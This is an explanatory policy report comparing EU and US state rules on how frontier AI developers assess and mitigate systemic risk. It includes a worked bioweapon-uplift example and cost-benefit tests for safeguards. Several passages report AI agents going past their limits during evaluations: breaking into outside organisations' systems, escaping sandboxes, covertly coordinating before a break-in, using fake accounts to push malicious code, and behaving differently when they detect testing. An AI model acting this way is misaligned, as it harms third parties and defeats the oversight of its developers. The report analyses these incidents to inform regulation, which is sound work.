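Under this law, a risk does not have to be specific to advanced technology or affect the market. Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They also warn that, without a definition, interested parties can shape what the term means. That would be a particular problem for certification. A certifier can test whether a model helps people culture a pathogen, but would struggle to certify that a platform's effect on civic discourse is acceptable.

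The two laws overlap when a large platform builds an AI model into its service. The AI Act's preamble then presumes that complying with the platform law is enough, unless significant risks outside that law emerge, such as a model that resists human control.

### Three cases

| Case | EU AI Act | The three state laws | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered above the casualty or damage threshold | Covered on large platforms |
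| Discrimination repeated across many deployments | Disputed | Not covered | Covered on large platforms |
| Slow loss of reliable public information | Probably not covered, except for deliberate manipulation | Not covered | Covered on large platforms |

Biological weapons are the clearest example of a covered risk. Less advanced models might also help an attacker, but Hacker and colleagues argue that a risk can be "specific" to advanced models if it is much greater with them. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists biological weapons among the risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess.

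The state laws exclude publicly accessible information only if it is available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion should therefore not apply to a protocol that a model assembled from forty papers and adapted to the user's equipment, even if every step appears in some published paper. A developer also cannot excuse itself by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

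Discrimination is a harder case. Suppose thousands of employers use one model to sort job applications, and it ranks older women slightly lower each time. The state laws do not apply, because there is no single incident and no one dies. This is partly a division of labour, since most other state AI laws focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

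Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, which mentions fundamental rights, even though machine-learning systems discriminated long before today's frontier models existed. They cite findings that implicit bias increases with size in some families of models, and add that companies use advanced models more widely. They admit that the evidence is mixed. They also expect the Commission to leave such cases, at least initially, to the rules for companies further down the supply chain. That expectation is probably a better guide than their conclusion to what developers will have to assess. The Digital Services Act explicitly includes non-discrimination, but it would not apply to an employer's internal screening software.

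For the third case, suppose that a popular model makes small factual errors in millions of answers. People repeat the errors online, and over several years journalists and courts find it harder to establish what is true. Chelli and colleagues (2024), cited by Hacker and colleagues, measured false output rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for the later GPT-4. If newer models make fewer errors, the harm isn't specific to the most advanced models, so it probably falls outside the AI Act's definition even if heavy use of those models increases the total damage. Deliberate manipulation is covered because the Code of Practice lists it.

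The state laws miss this harm because it doesn't arise from a single incident. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

A narrow definition of risk is safer if the liability relief is equally narrow, as in Connecticut's pilot. If a legislature combined SB 53's definition with the liability shield in the first version of SB 813, a developer could be protected from claims over dangerous medical advice even though no one had assessed that risk.

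### Dangerous models below the threshold

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the American figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Suppose developers learn each year to reach the same capability with a third of the computing power. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. By the third year it would be below even the EU's threshold, yet just as able to help make a weapon. New York's original law was more vulnerable to this problem because it also required training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations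 (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Models also improve after their original training. The state laws count any further training by the developer toward its total, but not improvements that require no training, such as better tools or more time to work on each problem. They also don't count further training by other people who download the model.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, although only the legislature can change them. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, which favours definitions based on computing power. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

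A capability threshold would match the danger more closely. For example, the duty could begin when a model gives expert-level help on a standard test of pathogen design. But a developer would learn the result only after training, and it usually runs the test itself. It would have to assess the model to find out whether it had a duty to assess it, which gives a careless developer a reason not to run the test.

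The EU's combination of thresholds seems better than either alone. Most of the relevant models can be identified early by the computing power used to train them, and the Commission can add others because of their capabilities or reach. But the Commission has to notice a dangerous model before it can add it, which will be difficult if the developer is small or has not released the model.

### Regulating models or companies

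Another reply is to regulate the company instead of the model. Ball's proposal does this because developers update their models often. A company-wide duty could also cover security, internal use and every model the company trains, including efficient ones below the computing threshold.

The state laws use revenue to decide which companies must write a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only their frontier models. A company with $50 billion in revenue could leave out a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Requiring the framework to cover all of a company's models would close this gap, and the company could deal with the harmless ones briefly.

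Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales does not qualify as a large frontier developer. The laws also count the revenue of affiliates, but only those under common control, so a wealthy minority investor's revenue is left out. Spending on AI research would be a better trigger, since it would cover a well-funded start-up before it had customers.

A test based on company size will miss a small team that trains a dangerous model cheaply or modifies one it has downloaded. Only a rule based on what the model can do would cover that team. The team would probably also have too few assets to pay damages, so a rule based only on company size would leave it with no duty to assess risks and little deterrent from liability.

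## How a developer assesses its own systemic risks

A developer covered by a self-assessment law must document its judgement that its model's risks are acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed procedure for reaching that judgement. California requires less analysis but makes developers publish more of what they write. In both places, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. An outside evaluator reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments in 2026. Both times it thought the risk was probably low, but found the evidence too weak to establish this.

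### The legal standing of the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Article 56 leaves the details of how to do this to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps to draw up. The Commission published the current Code in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, hosts online, covers the assessment of systemic risks. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about five to fifteen developers.

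Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, and signing doesn't earn them a certificate. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the default and straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission also presents it as a way to do so. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of complying with Article 55. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way to prove compliance, and the Commission can fine it if it has also breached the Act. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

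### The steps in the Code

The developer first writes its safety framework. The framework must set out tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier, and a forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier that the developer's models have reached so far. The developer must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

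Next, the developer identifies risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks, starting from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, and decide which of them are systemic. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios to write or how detailed they should be.

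The developer then collects evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as published research, incident records and expert interviews. The rest comes mostly from testing. The Code requires that testers have adequate time, and gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Testers also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could.

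Independent evaluators must also test the model unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The latter means that it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code's publication, if there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside testing by comparing its new model with one that nobody assessed under the Code.

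The developer uses this evidence to work out how the model's abilities could lead to the harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe it is. The estimates can be numbers or ratings such as "moderate".

The developer compares the estimate with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The comparison must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must define the tiers in advance, so they cannot adjust it flexibly just before a release. However, they can revise the framework between releases, as long as they record what they changed and why.

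If the risk is acceptable by these criteria, the developer may proceed. If not, it must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards, and then assess the risk again. By the time of release, it must give the AI Office a Model Report containing:

- its justification for proceeding, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test
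- any available reports from outside evaluators

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. It can also let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if the developer sends a shorter version first. The drafting chairs thought the AI Office had too few people for its job and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

The developer must repeat the assessment when something undermines the justification for release, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a near miss. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure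 to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property.

### One model through the biological-weapons branch

In this example, a developer is about to release a model that understands biology better than its predecessors. All the numbers are invented.

A developer must assess the risk of biological weapons, so its first judgement is which scenarios to consider. In one scenario, a person with an undergraduate degree tries to produce a known pathogen. In another, a trained team tries to make a pathogen more dangerous. A model could greatly help the lone person and be useless to the team, or the reverse, so a developer that writes only one scenario may run the wrong tests.

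The developer chooses the student. It tests the model on written questions, asks biologists to look for dangerous answers, and runs an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance. Eighty volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its refusals removed. Five of the 40 without the model succeed, compared with nine of the 40 with it.

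The success rate rises from 12.5 to 22.5 percent, an increase of 10 percentage points. But with so few volunteers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 7 points to an increase of about 27, so the result is consistent with both no help and a great deal of help. If the developer's framework puts the next risk tier at an increase of 15 points, the best estimate is below the tier, but much of the interval is above it. Whether the result counts as reaching the tier then depends on the size of the safety margin, which the Code doesn't specify.

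The developer also has to get from a laboratory task to an actual attack. A simple estimate might be:

extra successful attacks per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − b)

Here N is the number of people who seriously attempt an attack each year, p₀ is their chance of success without the model, p₁ is their chance with it, and b is the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop from getting help. If N is 20, the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers from getting help, the estimate is 0.004 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 250 years. With 100 attackers and safeguards that stop only half of them, the estimate is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. A careful developer could reach either estimate, because nobody has good data on N and the trial provides little evidence about p₁, since making a weapon involves much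 more than the test task.

Testers can measure b more directly by trying to get dangerous answers past the safeguards. But they can only try the attacks they think of, while the public will have months to find others.

The AI Office would receive the trial results, the sample conversations, the estimate and the reasons for accepting the risk. An expert reader could see that the conclusion depended on N and b, and ask for more evidence. If the developer had written only "moderate", the reader would have much less to challenge. If the developer wanted to connect the model to software for designing experiments after release, it would have to repeat the assessment first, because the volunteers in the trial did not have that software.

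Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### What California requires, and what companies have done

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it sets risk thresholds, applies mitigations, uses outside evaluators, protects its models and manages risks from its internal use of them. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

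| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the assessment | The AI Office sees the full report; the public sees a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The public sees the framework and summaries, from which the developer may redact trade secrets and security details |
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers with a safety margin for the four compulsory risks | Any thresholds the developer chooses to describe |
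| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | The developer describes how it uses them |
| Internal use of models | Part of the assessment throughout the model's life | Regular confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office |
| Near misses | Can trigger a new assessment | No duty to report them, as Gomez and colleagues note in the survey by Schwab and colleagues |
| Is it binding? | No, although the duties in Article 55 are | Yes, and the developer must also follow its own framework |

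The last row shows California's main advantage. A developer that breaks a promise in its published framework can owe up to $1 million for each violation, although this also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Anthropic may be an example. It has a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the second document weaker and complained that it contained no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company understandably doesn't want to be sued for improving an experimental practice it has written down, but the state can enforce only what the compliance document contains.

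The law still has little track record. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead author Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, describes a bargain in which California trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government the means to check their claims. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.) In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, the report still treated how detailed a framework should be as an open design question. It also called on California to improve its ability to conduct evaluations and to make sure that government learns enough about serious incidents. Most of these problems concern the state's ability to check companies' claims, which it would otherwise have to take on trust.

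Comparisons between companies' frameworks and the Code show what companies have promised. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the policies of eight developers with the Code's measures, such as the rule that a release decision must depend on whether the risk is acceptable. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Such comparisons go out of date quickly, and this one used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 has since replaced. Companies can also do well in them through good drafting, which takes little effort. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the Code, with example language and placeholders. The evidence behind a framework takes far more work to produce than the text, and only a few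 outsiders have been able to examine it.

### How Anthropic's assessments held up

Anthropic publishes long risk reports and has let METR review parts of them. In February 2026 it argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

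METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that came after the report, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), was more elaborate. Its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely. The report also includes a list of limitations and a review of the assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Anthropic disclosed lapses that a company wanting only to look safe would have left out. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), these included running unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources and training directly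 on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

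METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models as of July 2026 low. But it thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is worrying because capabilities are improving quickly. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it could rise as they improve, and the same methods could still lead Anthropic to report that it is low.

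The review also showed that a public summary can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR found a similar gap in the part of the August report about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of the report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly but had not doubled its speed. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly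 exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was true, but it made the result sound further from two than it was.

That review was part of a larger project that also produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For both, Anthropic shared the private version of its report and a lot of other non-public data. In the larger assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and arguably even a safety reason, but the public has to take METR's word for the conclusions.

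Anthropic began widening METR's access before these two studies appeared in November. On October 15, it announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. A law making the access compulsory could remove that objection.

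### Why self-assessments go wrong

A developer can miss problems it is looking for. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet, and reported three break-ins to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this quick, automated search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring, but Anthropic ran the wider search only after preparing for the outside review had exposed the mistake.

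Developers can also omit risks deliberately. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) borrows the phrase "strategic overlooking" from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where officials followed formal procedures while avoiding uncomfortable knowledge. An AI developer could do the same by writing scenarios that its model is sure to pass. The four compulsory risks in the Code make this harder but don't prevent it, because the developer still writes the scenarios.

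Tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers may use poor prompts, miss a software bug, or give the model too few attempts. If a model completes a difficult task in 2 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries ten times has only an 18 percent chance of seeing a success. An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance. More testing reduces this problem, but testers cannot use techniques that people invent later.

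A harder problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when observed would pass an assessment and then behave differently in use. The UK's AI Security Institute faced this question after testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

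Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being evaluated. Nobody can tell from the scores alone. The August risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The Code directs developers to minimise deception during tests but can't provide a reliable way to do so.

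A model may also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere, because it might do things it would otherwise avoid if it thinks its surroundings are fake. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told, in a test built by the company's partner, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This is a fair point in the developer's defence, but the model still entered other organisations' systems.

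Developers also revise their own thresholds. Calvin complained that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. The August risk report also updated two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since developers wrote their early thresholds with little idea of how the capabilities would arrive. But when a company changes a threshold in the same report that measures its models against it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the change is a correction or an excuse. A simple remedy would be to report results against both the old and the new threshold for a year or so.

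Developers assess their own risks under commercial pressure. Every week of testing delays a release, and Kierans and colleagues warn that competition encourages companies to put capabilities ahead of thorough safety work. Amodei argues that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier, because other companies are more likely to copy the practices of a leader. The argument may be right, but it also makes every delay look harmful to safety. Amodei points out that Anthropic has accepted commercial losses anyway, for instance by delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests aggressively.

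OpenAI has also acted on an inconvenient result. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model on August 7, 2026, after internal tests showed that the model had crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Self-assessment should work this way, but OpenAI had already had a serious incident by then.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

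In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had covertly communicated and cooperated beforehand. It groups the break-in with Anthropic's incidents as cases of agents escaping supposedly secure internal environments.

Earlier assessments had identified the risk of this kind of event. A year before, the Code had required developers to assess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, and it recommends keeping models in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from everything else. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside four developers, including OpenAI. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), its core finding was that these agents plausibly had the means,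 motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) cited breaking out of sandboxes as an example of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions.

The warnings were too general to indicate when an incident would happen or what form it would take. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (August 21, 2026) described OpenAI's officials as "caught unawares". On August 18 the company said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

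The timing of assessments was part of the problem. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at intervals before that. But the OpenAI agents did their damage during an evaluation, as did the models in the British and Anthropic incidents. Evaluators often turn safeguards off, with good reason, to see what a model can do, which makes testing one of the most dangerous uses of the model. A sensible developer would assess the risks of its testing programme before starting it.

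It is also unclear whether California's law would require a developer to report such an incident. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute how those conditions apply to a break-in during a hacking test. The Code's incident rules expressly cover serious cybersecurity breaches and set a five-day deadline for reporting them.

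Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents suggests that better tests would not have been enough. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two traits of the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It notes that Anthropic's earlier system cards, the documents the company publishes about each model, had already described both traits. Anthropic still ran the tests without making sure that the models were offline.

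## How proportionate mitigations are chosen

Once a developer has estimated a risk, it has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. In a negligence case, a court compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would have prevented. British safety law requires the same comparison but gives extra weight to safety. Other rules set a maximum level of risk regardless of cost. The EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's safety frameworks also use a maximum, but the developer chooses it.

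### Cost against expected harm

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would make the harm less likely but not prevent it entirely, P is the reduction in probability. A $1,000 alarm that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million fire from 1 percent to 0.5 percent prevents $5,000 of expected harm a year, so a careful owner would buy it.

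Courts had reasoned this way before Hand wrote the formula down. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors don't have it either.

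The formula counts everyone's losses. How much a developer actually spends also depends on how much of the loss it expects to pay for.

### Gross disproportion

British employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a practicable measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit is therefore still compulsory. The passage of the judgment that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, quotes requires the employer to make the calculation and show the disproportion, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the burden of proof is on the claimant.

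UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry draft that summarises HSE's view, turns the test into arithmetic. An operator may leave out a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The courts have never set a value for the factor. HSE has no formula for it either, but gives its inspectors rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they use 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. According to slides from a UKOPA (2006) meeting, the factor is rarely more than about 30.

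HSE doesn't let a company rely on this arithmetic alone. The company must start from established good practice and can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. The arithmetic matters most where good practice is missing or out of date. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* directs inspectors to its ALARP guidance when an activity is unusual or could cause a disaster, as at a nuclear plant, and frontier AI would meet both conditions.

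### Fixed limits

A regulator can instead set a fixed limit. It might decide, for example, that no neighbour of a chemical plant may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. If the plant can't meet the limit, it can't operate, however much the missing safeguards would cost.

British practice combines fixed limits with a duty to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The UKOPA slides divide risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. An operator must bring any risk out of the unacceptable region, whatever the cost. In the tolerable region, it keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

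### What the Code and the developers' frameworks use

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* bars developers from proceeding when a risk is unacceptable, and makes no exception for expensive safeguards. The Code includes a principle of proportionality, but mostly explains it in terms of how closely a developer should examine a risk and how much it should document.

The Code's rough equivalent of HSE's good practice is that developers should, in many cases, use at least state-of-the-art measures unless something simpler can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code also encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that block help with weapons without unduly hindering biomedical research. Precision matters for proportionality because legitimate users bear much of the burden of a crude safeguard.

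OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. For each way the harm could happen, OpenAI chooses safeguards, a way to measure their effectiveness and the level they must reach. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision. The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so outsiders can't tell how close a model is to exceeding it.

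OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both California's SB 53 and the EU Code, calls for safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release it without further safeguards. The framework's sections on accepting risk and choosing safeguards don't mention cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closer to a cost-benefit test. Each of the company's risk reports must explain whether, and why, the benefits of its models justify their risks. But this test applies to a whole model, while the Hand formula applies to each safeguard. Suppose a model brings the world $50 billion in benefits and causes $1 billion of expected harm. Its benefits justify its risks even if Anthropic left out a $1 million safeguard that would have halved the harm, which would be negligent under the Hand formula.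 The policy partly makes up for this by listing safeguards that Anthropic plans to keep in place, including filters against weapons requests and controls on who can bypass them.

### How the probability decides the result

In a hypothetical example, a model could cause a disaster costing $20 billion, and the developer puts the probability at 0.1 percent a year. The expected harm is therefore $20 million a year.

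Safeguard A costs $5 million a year and halves the probability of harm, which reduces the expected harm from $20 million to $10 million. The developer should therefore adopt it under any of the cost tests.

Safeguard B costs $15 million a year and cuts the remaining risk by 40 percent, which saves $4 million. Its cost exceeds its benefit, even when a disproportion factor of 3 raises the weighted benefit to $12 million. With a factor of 5, the weighted benefit is $20 million, so the developer must adopt the safeguard.

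Suppose the true probability is 1 percent. The expected harm is then $200 million, A reduces it to $100 million, and B saves $40 million, so B now passes without any disproportion factor.

In general, B saves $4 billion multiplied by the yearly probability of the disaster. The table gives the probability at which B becomes compulsory.

| Disproportion factor | B becomes compulsory at a yearly probability of |
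|---|---|
| 1 (cost alone) | 0.375 percent |
| 3 | 0.125 percent |
| 5 | 0.075 percent |
| 10 | 0.0375 percent |

With a factor of 3, a developer that estimates 0.13 percent has to spend $15 million a year on B, and one that estimates 0.12 percent can skip it. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Under self-assessment, the developer makes the estimate, so it largely decides its own mitigation.

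A fixed limit has the same weakness. If the limit is 0.04 percent a year, the developer that estimates the risk at 0.1 percent needs both safeguards, which reduce its estimate to 0.03 percent. If the true probability is 1 percent, both safeguards reduce it only to 0.3 percent, and the developer would release the model without knowing that the risk is more than seven times the limit.

The result also depends on the order in which the developer considers the mitigations. If B comes first, it saves 40 percent of the original $20 million, or $8 million, and passes with a factor of 3. A then saves $6 million of the remaining $12 million, so it passes as well. A developer that wants to avoid B can put A first, so a reviewer should check both orders.

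OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then made a new form of monitoring compulsory in reinforcement learning for its most capable models. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required, which is a large increase for a model that the company believes is harmless but seems small after a model has broken into another company.

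### When the probability is a guess

The example assumes that a developer can produce a number. The main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report instead use words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". This may be more honest than false precision, but a reader can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 1 percent or 0.1 percent. In the example, the choice of safeguards depends on that difference.

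Numerical estimates are not necessarily better. In the earlier biological-weapons example, two defensible sets of assumptions gave estimates that differed by a factor of 25, and an increase of less than fourfold in the probability is enough to move Safeguard B from failing to passing on cost alone.

HSE asks companies with poor data to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when they argue that they don't need another safeguard. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent, B saves between $400,000 and $40 million a year, and the developer could not show that B is grossly disproportionate. Since the British test puts the burden of proof on the company, the uncertainty would count in favour of the safeguard.

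A developer can also build in a safety margin. For example, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In a cost-benefit test, a tenfold margin on the probability has the same effect as a disproportion factor of 10. But the Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin, so a developer that underestimates the probability can also choose too small a margin.

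Neither method helps with a danger that nobody has listed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI deals with unknown risks by revising its framework once they become known. The critic would rather treat unknown dangers as a separate category of risk. That is sensible, but it is hard to say which safeguards would be proportionate to a danger nobody can describe. General measures such as monitoring, secure test environments and slower releases are probably the best candidates, because they work against many kinds of failure.

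### Harms without an agreed price

Cost-benefit tests also need a price for the harm. Regulators have one for ordinary accidents. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* values a permanently incapacitating illness at £193,100 and a minor one at £530.

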